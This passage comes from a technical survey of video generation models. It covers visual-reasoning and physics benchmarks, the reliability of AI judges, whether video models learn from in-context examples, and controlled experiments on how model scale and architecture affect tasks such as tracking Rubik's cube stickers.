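Seedance 2.0's score near 50 depends on how the tasks were chosen and scored, so it isn't the share of all visual tasks the model can do. He and colleagues tested each proposed task on several leading models and kept it only if at least one model solved a sample and at least one failed. This removed trivial and hopeless tasks, which made middling scores likely. They also multiplied a score for reaching the goal by a score for obeying the rules, so doing poorly on either lowers the result. A video that hardly moves breaks few rules but makes no progress,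 while one that jumps to the right ending may break several. Seedance did best at arranging, grouping and selecting objects (60.8) and worst at structured puzzles (44.6), where another model, MiniMax-H3, scored 50.6.

### Physics tests in *Apple-π*

Most physics tests ask whether a video looks right. The *Apple-π* researchers instead wrote quantities such as mass, speed and angle onto the first frame and tested five skills separately:

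1. Reproduce the written quantities.
2. Isolate the relevant objects.
3. Choose the right physical law from four options and fill in the numbers.
4. Show where the objects will be at a given moment.
5. Generate the whole motion.

Each model made three attempts at each of the five tests on all 400 scenes, producing 6,000 responses. Seedance scored 0.597 on copying the quantities, 0.478 on choosing the law and 0.315 on generating the motion. Veo 3.1 scored 0.408, 0.325 and 0.160, respectively. Supplying the quantities in the text prompt instead of the picture hardly changed Veo's average, so misreading the labels was not the main problem. In one typical failure, the video still showed the arrow marking an object's initial velocity, but the object moved in the wrong direction.

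Motion was difficult even for the best video model, Seedance, and harder when a scene combined several physical laws, as when a ball rolls down a slope and then flies off the end. Seedance averaged 0.389 on these scenes and between 0.450 and 0.510 on the groups of scenes governed by a single law.

Image generators with built-in language understanding did much better overall. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored 0.704 and Google's Nano Banana 2 0.699. The average favours image models because four of the five tests need only a final picture, and some of those reward clear writing more than knowledge of movement. The image generators' lead over Seedance was smaller on the motion test (about 0.41 against 0.315), where they drew a few key moments instead of a full video. The best image generator on *VBVR-Pro*, Nano Banana Pro, also outscored Seedance, 56.4 to 49.9, though Seedance was better at tasks that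 transform objects over time.

These comparisons weaken the case that general visual skill comes from video training. The strongest image generators may be ahead because they are built on language models, which have learned from far more text about puzzles and physics. But none of the developers has published enough about its training for others to test this explanation.

### How far to trust the scores

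He's team and *Apple-π* relied at least partly on AI judges, which can score wrong answers too high and correct ones too low. Xu and colleagues found that three leading judges gave at least 0.80 to a video in which mixed colours came out wrong, while a correct answer to another puzzle scored as low as 0.24. When the researchers ran the judges again on the same videos, most judges' scores changed in 55% to 93% of cases, though never by more than 0.22.

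Xu's team compared the judges with human preferences between pairs of videos. GPT-5.5 matched individual human votes 54% of the time, and the team's own scoring programs matched them just over 60% of the time. The highest possible rate is about 77%, because people disagree with each other. In *VGI-Bench*, the judge matched human preferences on 73% of pairs. Errors of this size make individual scores unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain the 19-point gap between Seedance and Veo 3.1, which also appears when fixed programs do the scoring.

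Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, have scored highly on *VBVR-Pro*. *Solve Vision with Code* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave them the benchmark's starting images and instructions. Each agent had 30 minutes and one attempt to write a program that drew the answer as a video, without using an image or video generator. OpenAI's Codex scored 92.3, Anthropic's Claude Code 89.4 and Google's Gemini CLI 89.3. The benchmark suits coding agents because its puzzles have exact answers and simple shapes that a program can measure and redraw. The same approach would be of little use for animating a silk scarf falling over a vase, which Veo 3 did correctly in 8 of 12 attempts.

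The image and the instruction are therefore enough to solve these puzzles, so missing information doesn't explain the video models' low scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve Veo's mazes from a picture in 2025, but its successors can solve most puzzles of this kind when given time and tools. This makes the prompt-rewriter problem more serious, because if a future video system passes such a test, the language model that rewrites its prompts may have worked out the answer first.

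## Whether video models learn from examples in their context

The results for Veo, Sora and Seedance described so far are almost all zero-shot. GPT-3 stood out because worked examples in the prompt improved its answers, often by more in larger models. A video model may follow instructions well simply because it has learned to match words to pictures, so zero-shot success is weak evidence that it could learn from examples.

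Each of Veo 3's analogy puzzles included one example of the change to copy. The puzzles were therefore one-shot, although Wiedemer and colleagues describe Veo as a zero-shot learner. Veo 3 failed on reflections and rotations, but because each puzzle had only one example, the test can't show whether more would have helped.

### An experiment to match GPT-3's

A matching experiment would need a family of video models of different sizes, all with the same training data. With the weights fixed, researchers would give each model k example clips and then a new opening scene to continue. All the clips would follow a rule that the prompt doesn't state, for instance that red balls bounce off a wall and blue balls stick to it. If A(N, k) is the accuracy of a model with N parameters after k examples, the gain from the examples is

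G(N, k) = A(N, k) − A(N, 0)

The GPT-3 pattern would be a gain that grows with k, and grows faster in larger models.

Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. Unrelated clips of the same length would show whether extra video helps regardless of its content. Reversing the rule, so that blue balls bounce and red ones stick, would help show whether the model learns the rule from the examples or recognizes one it already knows, as reversed labels did for language models. Each existing study lacks some parts of this design, and those that come closest used small models.

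### Still pictures as examples

In *Sequential Modeling Enables Scalable Learning for Large Vision Models*, Bai, Geng and colleagues (2023) built a close visual counterpart to GPT-3. They trained four transformers, with 300 million to 3 billion parameters, on the same 420 billion visual tokens and no text. The models predicted these tokens in order, with 256 tokens per image and up to 16 images in the context. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the largest model took about 7.6 × 10^21 FLOP to train, about a fortieth of GPT-3's compute.

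The researchers set each task with a prompt containing five pairs of images, such as photographs with drawings of their edges, followed by a new photograph. They measured the perplexity of the right answer. Larger models had lower perplexity on all four tasks: finding edges, dividing a scene into objects, estimating depth, and estimating the angles of surfaces.

This resembles GPT-3's result, but this comparison always used five examples, so the larger models may have been better at drawing edges with or without examples. The format was also not new to them, because the training data included sequences of eight image pairs with the same kind of annotation.

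Bai's team varied how many earlier frames the model saw when continuing a video. Giving it 11 frames instead of one cut the perplexity of the next frame from about 62 to 48, a drop of about 0.25 in loss per token. Adding more frames didn't help. Like Anthropic's comparison of the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage, this test measures how well a model uses the earlier part of a sequence. It doesn't show that the model can learn a task from one video and apply it to another.

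Some prompts failed because the model inferred the wrong task. When the examples showed counting, it treated them as a style change and drew a pear-shaped apple. Bai and colleagues considered the question of emergence in large vision models "wide open".

Khatri, Landgraf and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Size*, tested whether a 7-billion-parameter version of this model followed its examples or only recognised familiar tasks. They gave it two example pairs and changed how the answers were drawn. The model had learned to draw black edges on a white background, and its edge-detection score fell from 23.0 to 7.5 out of 100 when the examples showed white edges on black. Switching depth maps from a grey scale to a blue-to-red one raised its error from 0.33 to 0.54. Returning the original photograph would have given a slightly lower error, 0.52.

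These changes resemble replacing "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary labels, which large language models can learn to use. The vision model instead tended to perform whichever trained task looked most similar, which is a visual form of task recognition.

Khatri and colleagues also trained a model with 1 million parameters on 70,000 images. It scored 31.0 on edge detection, beating a model 7,000 times its size, but it too failed when the answers were drawn in unfamiliar colours. They conclude that making models larger doesn't overcome the problem, but their comparison can't establish this because the two models also differ in architecture and training data. The smaller GPT-3 models couldn't follow reversed labels either, so a failure at 7 billion parameters doesn't rule out success at a larger scale.

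The same study shows that a score can fail to reflect what a model has learned. When the task was to add colour to grey photographs, the unchanged grey photograph scored higher than every model's attempt on all four image measures. The 7-billion-parameter model did colour its picture, but it scored lower because its compression changed fine details. A few-shot test for video would need a score that doesn't reward copying the input.

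### A video model shown another video

*Video In-context Learning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is the closest match to the proposed experiment. The researchers trained autoregressive transformers with 300 million, 700 million and 1.1 billion parameters on ordinary videos. Each training sequence contained 16 frames from a single video. In the main test, they gave the model eight frames of someone performing an action, such as pulling an object from left to right, and then four frames of a different scene. The model generated the next four frames, with no change to its weights. They call this zero-shot because training never paired a demonstration with a new scene. In GPT-3's terms it is one-shot, because the prompt contains an example.

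The main measure of success was a probe, a small classifier that predicts the action from the model's internal activity while the model generates the new frames. The table compares results for demonstrations of the right action with results for randomly chosen demonstrations.

| Parameters | Probe accuracy, right action | Gain over a random demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 300M | 19.5% | 2.5 points |
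| 700M | 31.6% | 3.5 points |
| 1.1B | 36.7% | 7.5 points |

The gain triples with model size, which is the GPT-3 pattern on a small scale. Zhang and colleagues say the ability to imitate follows a scaling law, but three models that differ in size by less than a factor of four can't establish one. Most of the improvement in the middle column doesn't come from the demonstration. Subtracting the gains shows that accuracy with random demonstrations rose by about 12 points from the smallest model to the largest.

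The probe may also exaggerate the effect. The demonstration shows the right action, so a probe could score well by detecting traces of the demonstration in the model's internal activity, even if none of that information appears in the new frames. A separate classifier, given only the finished videos, measured a much smaller benefit. It identified the right action in 22.9% of videos made without a demonstration and 24.7% of those made with one.

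The team also varied the number of examples for the largest model. Probe accuracy was 29.6% with no examples, 35.6% with one four-frame demonstration and 37.2% with two. Accuracy on finished videos was 22.9%, 22.9% and 24.2%, respectively. A single eight-frame demonstration did about as well as two four-frame ones, so the small gain from the second demonstration may come from the extra frames rather than the extra example.

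Human raters also saw some effect. Ten volunteers rated 20 pairs of videos that the model generated after demonstrations of opposite actions. They gave it 3.0 out of 5 for producing opposite results, while the best of three earlier models got 2.1. These results are reasonable evidence that a frozen video model can use an example to some extent. But pulling an object to the left is a familiar action, so the demonstration may only have helped the model select an action it could already produce.

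### Models trained to use a second clip

Work on larger video models uses the term "in-context" more loosely. In *World-in-Context* (2026), the context consists of tokens for the user's controls, such as the camera's path and whether the view is first-person or third-person. The model could sometimes switch views during a video, although each training clip showed only one view. Switching combines familiar controls in a new way, but the model didn't learn it from examples in the prompt.

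In *Video Diffusion Transformers are In-Context Learners* (2024), Fei, Qiu and colleagues joined several clips into one long or wide video and gave CogVideoX, an open model with 5 billion parameters, a single prompt describing all the clips. For each kind of task, they then fine-tuned the model on 100 to 200 videos using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The resulting model could show the same boy looking sad, happy and disgusted in separate clips, or fill in a missing clip to match the others.

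The clips give one another a consistent character and style, but they aren't worked examples of a task, and the model learns the task from fine-tuning. Fei and colleagues present sample videos without measuring success, and they use only one model size, so their results can't show whether the ability grows with scale.

RealGeneral and Video-as-Prompt, both from 2025, also train video models to use visual context. RealGeneral treats various image-generation tasks as predicting frames in a sequence, and Video-as-Prompt uses a reference video to show the model the effect a user wants.

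*Mitty* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the best measurements of how much such a model relies on its context. The researchers fine-tuned the open model Wan 2.2 on thousands of matching clips of human hands and robot arms. Given a video of a person doing a task, the model generates a video of a robot doing the same. On the main dataset, three experts judged 91% of its videos successful. The rate was 65% for a version without the human video and 88% for one without the written task description, so the model clearly used the video.

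But the human video shows the exact movement the robot has to reproduce, so it is more like a sentence to translate than an example of a translation. The model learned how to translate from its training pairs. A version with 14 billion parameters reached 93%, compared with 91% for the 5-billion one, but the larger model trained for half as many steps, so the comparison is a poor test of scale.

Acuaviva and colleagues (2025) use "few-shot" in yet another sense in *From Generation to Generalization: Emergent Few-Shot Learning in Video Diffusion Models*. They fine-tune added weights on a few examples of a task, whereas GPT-3 used its examples without any such training. Their results may show that pretraining has given a video model skills that are easy to adapt.

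### Robots that follow a demonstration video

This ability would be useful in robotics because filming a person is easier than programming a robot. Several systems from 2026 build on world action models, which predict both future video and the robot movements that go with it. *Zero-WAM* (2026) includes human demonstrations paired with robot behaviour in its training data, so that the robot can follow a new human video without updating the model's weights. The paper contrasts this with WAM-TTT, an earlier system that updates a small memory from human videos when the robot is in use.

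*Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents LingBot-VA 2.0, which also accepts human videos as prompts. Its developers trained it from scratch to predict video in chronological order. They argue that converting a bidirectional model to do this later, using scarce robot data, can erode what the model learned from web video. Both systems were deliberately trained to follow demonstrations, so success would show that such training works, but not that the ability emerges from ordinary video.

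*Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that needs no extra training but relies on a language model instead of a video generator. GPT-6 Astra controls a simulated robot and can consult one demonstration of each task, recorded in a different scene. The agent looks at key frames and a written outline before planning, then opens short clips when it needs detail, such as just before gripping an object.

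This method raised success from 92.6% to 96.5% on one benchmark, and from 86.7% to 95.8%, or 11 more tasks, on a sample of 120 tasks from another. On the longest tasks, it added up to 12 points, while showing the agent the key frames alone or the whole video added at most 2. Even a strong language model therefore seems to need help finding the relevant part of a video. Some of the gain may also come from the written outline, which lists the task's goals and what each stage achieved.

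### Models that answer questions about video

Models that watch videos and answer in words are easier to test because their answers are simple to score. In *Demo-ICL*, Dong, Tian and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about instructional videos, such as what a cook should do next. As a demonstration, the model received either written steps or a second video of a similar task. The table shows accuracy for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, on 500 questions for each type of demonstration.

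| Demonstration | Model size | Without it | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 7B | 26.0% | 32.8% | 6.8 points |
| Written steps | 72B | 24.2% | 45.0% | 20.8 points |
| Another video | 7B | 26.2% | 28.0% | 1.8 points |
| Another video | 72B | 25.2% | 25.6% | 0.4 points |

When given written steps, the larger model gained three times as much as the smaller one, as GPT-3's results would suggest. When given a video, neither model gained more than chance could explain, since a gain of 0.4 points is only two questions. A model that learns from text in its context may therefore not learn from video.

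However, the two kinds of demonstration weren't equally helpful. The written steps came from the subtitles of the video in the question, so the model could look up the next one. The demonstration video showed someone else doing a similar task, and the model had to work out which parts matched. When Dong and colleagues gave their own 7-billion-parameter model the same video as both demonstration and question, its accuracy rose from 30.4% to 38.6%. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from transferring steps from one video to another.

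Scale alone had not helped, but after Dong and colleagues trained their model on instructional videos and demonstration questions, its gain from a second video rose from −1.0 to 4.4 points. A model that can answer questions about a demonstration can't necessarily generate a video that follows it, so these results aren't direct evidence about Veo or Sora.

### Why examples may help video generators less

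One obstacle is the length of the context. With Chimera's compression, ten five-second example clips and a new one would take about 116,000 tokens. Standard attention compares every pair of tokens, so 11 clips would require 121 times as many comparisons as one clip at every denoising step. Shorter clips and stronger compression would reduce the computation. The imitation models of 2024 could handle only 16 frames, including the ones they generated.

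Training clips may also contain too little of the repetition that helped small transformers learn to use their context. A few seconds of continuous video seldom show someone doing the same task twice with different objects. LingBot-VA 2.0 reports that neighbouring segments are so alike that predicting only the next one rewards copying, so it trains the model to predict several segments ahead.

The imitation experiment complicates this explanation, because its models were trained on single videos and a demonstration still guided them somewhat. When the largest model was given a demonstration of the right action, fine-tuning it on pairs of clips showing the same action raised its probe accuracy from 36.7% to 40.7%. Fine-tuning on ordinary continuous clips from the same dataset raised it more, to 48.8%. Repeated examples in training may therefore matter less for copying a familiar action than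 for learning a new rule.

Joint denoising could be a further obstacle, because it may give a model no practice in using a clean example to work out a noisy answer. *Mitty* avoids this by adding noise only to the robot's video, not the human's. Diffusion models can also learn from proper example pairs, at least with still images. *Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026) describes an earlier system, Prompt Diffusion, that performs vision tasks from a pair of example images and a new picture. Researchers trained both models specifically to use this kind of context, whereas GPT-3 picked up the ability from ordinary text.

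## Controlled experiments on scale in video training

Researchers can't isolate the effect of scale by comparing successive versions of Veo and Sora, so they have to train their own video models on scenes where they can calculate the right outcome. The most detailed experiment of this kind is the Rubik's Cube study that Guo and colleagues published in September 2026.

### Nine turns of a small cube

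Each video shows a 2×2×2 cube that starts solved and goes through nine turns listed in the prompt. A fixed camera shows three of the six faces, or 12 of the 24 stickers. As the cube turns, stickers leave the picture and later return in different places, so a model has to keep track of colours it can't see. The starting position and the turns determine every later position, so a program can check each visible sticker.

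The team trained models of seven sizes, from 20 million to about 1 billion parameters, on up to 8 million videos, using each video once. Each size had an autoregressive version, which generated one latent frame at a time, and a bidirectional version. The main score, frame accuracy, is the share of the nine frames after a turn that show all 12 visible stickers in the right colour. The team measured it on 100 turn sequences that didn't occur in the training videos.

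With little compute, a smaller model did far better than a larger one. At about 0.1 PF-days, the autoregressive model with 70 million parameters got 44.6% of frames right, while the one with a billion parameters got 0.3%. The larger model reached 83.7% after 3.14 PF-days.

Part of the reason is that a larger model trains on fewer videos with the same compute. The billion-parameter model needs roughly ten times as many operations per training video as the 70-million-parameter model. It also learned more slowly from the same videos. After 1.5 million videos each, it got 3.7% of frames right, compared with 41.0% for the smaller model. By 5 million videos, it had overtaken all the other models, as the table of autoregressive models shows.

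| Parameters | Frames right, average over nine turns | After the ninth turn | After the ninth turn, given the true earlier video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20M | 33.9% | 0% | 5% |
| 30M | 42.2% | 0% | 9% |
| 70M | 52.6% | 0% | 22% |
| 120M | 48.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 270M | 63.6% | 3% | 38% |
| 550M | 64.6% | 5% | 45% |
| 1B | 71.0% | 10% | 45% |

Whether scale appears to help depends on how much training the models have had. The 70-million-parameter model did better than the billion-parameter model after 1.5 million videos, but worse after 5 million. More training did not make up for small size, as the 120-million-parameter model improved only from 48.1% to 49.3% between 5 and 8 million videos.

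The largest model's late start may partly reflect its learning rate. Guo and colleagues chose the rate in short trials with a 35-million-parameter model and used it for every size. Yin's team had found video models particularly sensitive to learning rate, and the best value often falls as models grow. All the runs also used the same random seed, so chance could explain why the 120-million-parameter model did worse than the 70-million-parameter one.

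### Lower loss without better videos

After training on those 1.5 million videos, the billion-parameter model had a lower loss than the 70-million one but was worse at carrying out turns, colouring stickers and getting whole frames right. The loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found for language models applied regardless of model size. In the cube experiments, each size would need its own threshold, although within a single model a lower loss generally went with higher accuracy.

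One likely cause is that the loss averages over everything in the video, including the cube's shape, edges and motion. The 270-million-parameter model drew convincing cubes after 0.034 PF-days. In one example that Guo and colleagues followed through training, it needed about 17 times as much compute to get all 12 stickers right after four turns. A large model could therefore lower its loss quickly by drawing a better cube while still getting the colours wrong.

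The team also measured loss under easier conditions than accuracy, because the autoregressive models receive the true earlier frames instead of the ones they generated. To see how much this matters, the researchers gave each model the true video up to the start of a turn. This raised the billion-parameter model's accuracy after the ninth turn from 10% to 45%. Accumulated mistakes therefore explain much of the failure late in the video, but the model still got more than half of these frames wrong without them.

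Multiple-choice tests of language models have less of this second problem, because the answer is usually one token that the model predicts from given text. This may be one reason loss predicted performance better in Du's experiments.

### How much the architecture mattered

Before comparing sizes, Guo and colleagues trained nine models of about 95 million parameters each on the same million videos. The models differed in shape, from many narrow layers to a few wide ones, and in how many latent frames they generated at a time.

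| Shape | Frames generated at a time | Turns followed | Stickers right | Frames right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 narrow layers | One | 17.2% | 25.4% | 3.7% |
| 22 narrow layers | Four | 6.3% | 22.2% | 0.8% |
| 22 narrow layers | All | 7.3% | 21.6% | 0.3% |
| 14 medium layers | One | 72.4% | 52.0% | 24.3% |
| 14 medium layers | Four | 9.7% | 22.5% | 1.7% |
| 14 medium layers | All | 6.8% | 21.6% | 0.6% |
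| 10 wide layers | One | 90.8% | 78.2% | 37.2% |
| 10 wide layers | Four | 79.9% | 63.1% | 25.1% |
| 10 wide layers | All | 8.3% | 21.7% | 0.8% |

Frame accuracy ranged from 0.3% to 37.2% among models of the same scale. Even among the models that generated one frame at a time, moving parameters from depth to width raised accuracy tenfold. A well-shaped model with 20 million parameters later got 31.1% of frames right after training on 3 million videos. A team that started with 22 narrow layers could have wrongly concluded that the ability needs a much larger model.

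These figures describe models early in training and don't show the limit of any design. Bidirectional models improved with more training and more parameters, but none of the 265 versions the team tested got a whole video right. That failure matters for the comparison with commercial systems because many video models also generate all their frames jointly.

### Partial credit on video

The cube study can test whether all-or-nothing scoring hides gradual progress on video, because its scores are nested. A frame counts as correct only if all 12 stickers are correct, and a video counts as correct only if all nine frames are.

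The p^L formula predicts far too few fully correct frames. The best model in the table got 78.2% of stickers right. If the errors were independent, only 0.782^12, or about 5%, of its frames would be fully correct, but 37.2% were. For the 14-layer model, which got 52.0% of stickers right, the formula predicts 0.04%, but the measured figure was 24.3%. Errors cluster because a wrong turn misplaces several stickers at once and later frames are much harder than earlier ones.

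Partial credit also shows that the worst models had barely begun to learn the turns. The five models that got under 2% of frames right all got about 22% of stickers right and followed 6% to 10% of turns. Random guessing would get 17% of stickers right, since there are six colours, and 6% of turns, since there are 18 to choose from.

The partial-credit scores could also change abruptly. Among the models that generated four frames at a time, the 10-layer model had a loss only 6% lower than the 14-layer model, but it got 63.1% of stickers right, compared with 22.5% for the 14-layer model. Scoring therefore can't explain the large differences between these designs. Testing whether it would explain a jump between sizes would take several runs at each size.

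If errors were independent, the billion-parameter model would get about 20% of whole videos right at the end of training (0.837^9). The curve that Guo and colleagues fitted to whole-video accuracy gives about 36% at that amount of compute. Two factors make the true rate differ from the simple estimate, one raising it and the other lowering it.

If errors are independent, uneven accuracy across frames lowers the chance of getting a whole video right. Two frames with chances of 100% and 50% are both right 50% of the time, while two with 75% each are both right 56% of the time, although the average is the same. After 5 million videos, the largest model averaged 71.0% accuracy across frames but got only 10% of final frames right. Under that assumption, it would get at most 1.5% of whole videos right, compared with 4.6% (0.71^9) if all nine frames were equally accurate.

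Persistent errors raise whole-video accuracy for a given per-frame accuracy. Once a model has put a sticker in the wrong place, later turns usually carry the mistake along, so the wrong frames pile up in the same videos and leave others entirely correct. If a model never recovered from a mistake, its whole-video accuracy would equal its accuracy on the last frame. Given the fitted 36%, persistence seems to matter more than unevenness here.

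Some partial scores measure a different skill rather than partial progress on the same one. An autoregressive model with about 274 million parameters learned to turn a cube but not to keep track of its state. In a separate test on 1,000 sequences, it made the right ninth turn 80.6% of the time, but all the visible stickers were correct afterwards in only 0.3% of videos.

### Keeping track of what is out of view

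Learning the rules of the cube is not what makes the video task hard. Guo and colleagues trained transformers with only 2.8 million parameters to predict the colours of the 12 visible stickers as a list, without any video. After 20 turns, the autoregressive model was right 94.0% of the time and the bidirectional model 99.9%. The bidirectional model took about 0.0004 PF-days to train, so joint prediction is not an obstacle in itself.

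Showing all six faces made the video task much easier. With models of about 270 million parameters, the autoregressive model's frame accuracy rose from 34.7% to 93.4%, and its accuracy after the ninth turn rose from 1% to 88%. The bidirectional model's frame accuracy rose only from 27.9% to 42.9%, and it never got the ninth turn right. The researchers caution that showing all the faces also changes what the model has to draw, so memory may not account for the whole difference. But the extra faces gave the model 12 more stickers to get right, which would normally lower the score.

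Hidden objects are a problem for commercial models too. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* (2026) tests whether a process, such as water filling a glass or ice melting on a hot surface, continues while it is hidden. The scene is blocked by an object, the lights are dimmed or the camera turns away, and the test checks what has changed when the scene is visible again. According to Paper Notes' summary of the paper, the best models, including Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, had success rates below 10% on its 225 tasks.

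*MemoBench* reports a similar problem on 360 synthetic and real clips in which an object changes while hidden. The videos often looked coherent, but the object didn't always reappear in the right condition. *Benchmarking whether video world models remember off-screen change* found that scores for what stays in view are closely correlated across models (0.97), but only loosely related to scores for what happens after the camera returns. Giving a model more of the scene it had already shown mostly helped it reproduce the old view.

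These tests compare finished products, so they can't show whether scale reduces the problem. Guo and colleagues point to a closer match, an August 2026 study by Joonghyuk Shin and colleagues. It uses a shell game to test whether a model can keep track of a hidden object, as things change places, for longer than it had to in training.

In the cube experiments, teaching the model sticker colours directly helped more than making it larger. The team also trained the 20-million-parameter model to predict the colours of all 24 stickers, then fed the predicted colours of the visible ones back into the video generator. With the same 3 million videos, frame accuracy rose from 31.1% to 67.3%. A 550-million-parameter model without these additions needed about 30 times as much compute to reach 67.1%.

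The drawback is that someone has to define and label the state, which is easy for a cube but hard for a street. Video games are an intermediate case because the game already records its state. *StatePlay* (2026) trained a game simulator on 10,000 five-second clips labelled with the player's actions and the state of the game. The simulator scored 0.947 for predicting the state, while other game models often produced believable pictures that broke the rules. Such results are encouraging for builders of simulators, but the skill is not emergent, since the developers taught it on purpose.

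### Simple physics inside and outside the training range

A model that has learned a law of motion should be able to apply it to speeds absent from its training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested this with simulated balls that rolled at a constant speed, collided or fell in a curve. They trained diffusion models with 22 to 310 million parameters on 30,000 to 3 million videos. Each model received three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. A program measured the error in each ball's velocity.

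Within the range of sizes and speeds used in training, larger models and more data reduced the error substantially. For rolling balls, it fell from 0.022 for the smallest model with the least data to 0.012 for the largest with the most. The measuring program itself had an error of 0.010, so there was little left to improve.

Outside that range, the largest model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as high, and scale brought no consistent improvement. The 90-million-parameter model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328 when the training data grew tenfold, then rose to 0.358 when the data grew tenfold again. A model with 456 million parameters did no better.

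The models' failures suggest that they were copying similar training videos. Kang and colleagues trained a model only on fast balls rolling left or right. When shown a slow ball rolling right, it sometimes made the ball reverse direction. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a red square into a ball immediately after the opening frames, and it made the same kind of swap in all 1,400 tests. When features conflicted, the models matched colour first, then size, then speed, and shape last.

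The results were different for new combinations of familiar things. The researchers used a more complicated simulator in which objects fall and hit one another. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, giving 70 possible combinations, ten of which never appeared in training. People judged whether each video broke the laws of physics.

| Parameters | Combinations in training | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations | Similarity to the true video, new combinations (PSNR, higher is better) |
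|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456M | 6 | 3% | 67% | 25.5 |
| 456M | 30 | 3% | 18% | 27.1 |
| 456M | 60 | 2% | 10% | 27.3 |
| 90M | 60 | 3% | 24% | 27.0 |

Each extra combination added 100,000 videos to the training set, so variety and quantity grew together. But all the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with more combinations trained on a wider variety of videos without processing more in total. Increasing model size also helped, lowering the share of implausible videos from 24% to 10%.

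PSNR, which changes continuously with the difference between pixels, also improved much more from 6 to 30 combinations than from 30 to 60. The large drop in implausible videos is therefore not just an effect of yes-or-no judgements. Three levels of variety are too few to tell whether there was a threshold in between.

Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is not enough for video models to discover physical laws. Their results support this for models trained on a narrow range of examples. Web video covers many more speeds and sizes, so fewer situations fall outside the training data. Smaller gaps in the data helped in their own tests. When they left out a wide range of speeds, the model made balls that should have moved at those speeds go too fast or too slow. It generated most of the missing speeds correctly when they narrowed the gap.

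The disagreement is therefore about whether training video can cover enough situations. If it included something close to every situation, a model that interpolates could appear to know physical laws. Kang and colleagues doubt that this is feasible, because real scenes vary continuously in so many ways at once. They also note that language models copy familiar cases in a similar way when they do arithmetic. Because both kinds of model fail in this way, the failure is poor evidence that they are fundamentally different, and language models became useful despite it.

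Later work mostly accepts their diagnosis. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current video models pick up regularities, such as objects usually falling downward, but don't enforce physical laws. In *Learning How the World Evolves* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues changed the model to help it extrapolate. Their method calculates part of the motion by numerical integration, much as one can work out a position from a speed, so the network has less to predict. As with the sticker labels, the developers supply a structure that they don't expect scale to produce.

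### Fine-tuning on a hundred kinds of puzzle

*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), known as VBVR, covers a much broader set of skills than simulated balls and cubes do. Over 50 researchers and engineers wrote programs that generate videos of puzzles, such as collecting a key in a maze, sorting shapes by size or predicting a bounce. The training set has a million clips, 10,000 for each of 100 kinds of puzzle. The test uses new examples of 50 of those kinds, plus 50 kinds that don't occur in training.

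The team fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 by training a small set of added weights on up to 500,000 clips. It repeated the experiment with LTX-2.3, which has a different design. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Training clips | Wan 2.2, kinds in training | Wan 2.2, new kinds | LTX-2.3, kinds in training | LTX-2.3, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.412 | 0.329 | 0.390 | 0.319 |
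| 100,000 | 0.701 | 0.545 | 0.458 | 0.335 |
| 200,000 | 0.767 | 0.611 | 0.570 | 0.446 |
| 300,000 | 0.763 | 0.601 | 0.592 | 0.430 |
| 400,000 | 0.771 | 0.593 | 0.591 | 0.443 |
| 500,000 | 0.760 | 0.610 | 0.580 | 0.453 |

On new kinds of puzzle, Wan 2.2's score rose from 0.329 to 0.610, with all of the gain coming in the first 200,000 training clips. People scored 0.988. Across both halves of the test, the fine-tuned Wan 2.2 scored 0.685 and people scored 0.974. Without this training, Sora 2 scored 0.546 and Veo 3.1 scored 0.480.

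Much of what the model learned carried over to new kinds of puzzle. Its score rose by 0.348 on the kinds it had trained on and by 0.281 on the new ones, about four-fifths as much. The researchers describe a persistent gap of about 15 points between the two, but Wan 2.2 already scored 8 points lower on the new kinds before any fine-tuning, possibly because they are harder for it.

The paper calls the improvement an early sign of "emergent generalization", but it isn't emergent in the sense that Wei and colleagues defined. Model size never changes, the score on new puzzles is well above zero from the start, and most of the improvement comes early. LTX-2.3's results look a little more like a threshold, since the model barely improved on new puzzles with 100,000 clips and then gained 11 points with the next 100,000. This is weak evidence of a sudden change, because there was only one run at each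 amount of data and five examples of each puzzle.

A score of 0.329 is also hard to interpret because the test gives partial credit. In one puzzle, the model has to move a triangle along arrows from a green circle to a red one. Half the marks are for keeping the circles' colours, so a video in which nothing moves could earn them. But in the key puzzle, a video in which the player doesn't move scores zero. A model might therefore average around 0.3 while solving few puzzles completely, and an all-or-nothing version of the test could show a much steeper rise.

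Some of the gain probably comes from the fine-tuned model changing the scene less. The researchers observed that the original Wan 2.2 often changed objects or the layout when they should have stayed fixed, and that fine-tuning largely improved this. On a general test of video quality, the score for amount of motion fell from 0.53 to 0.41 after fine-tuning. Keeping a scene stable is useful and may well be necessary for solving puzzles, but it isn't the same as learning to reason about new puzzles.

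The new kinds of puzzle may not have been very different from the others. Two puzzles on the full list involve deleting symbols, and at least one of them was among the new kinds. All the puzzles also share a template and a plain drawing style, so a model can apply what it learned from some puzzles to others in ways that would help less with ordinary footage.

The researchers see the plateau as a sign of limits in current video models. They particularly suspect the network that encodes the prompt, which may not capture details such as order and number. The plateau could also reflect a lack of variety, since going from 200,000 to 500,000 clips gave the model more examples of the same 100 puzzles but no new kinds of puzzle. In the regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues, adding data without adding tasks didn't help small transformers with new tasks unless the training data already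 covered enough different tasks. In Kang's experiments, generated videos of falling objects also improved when the training videos became more varied.

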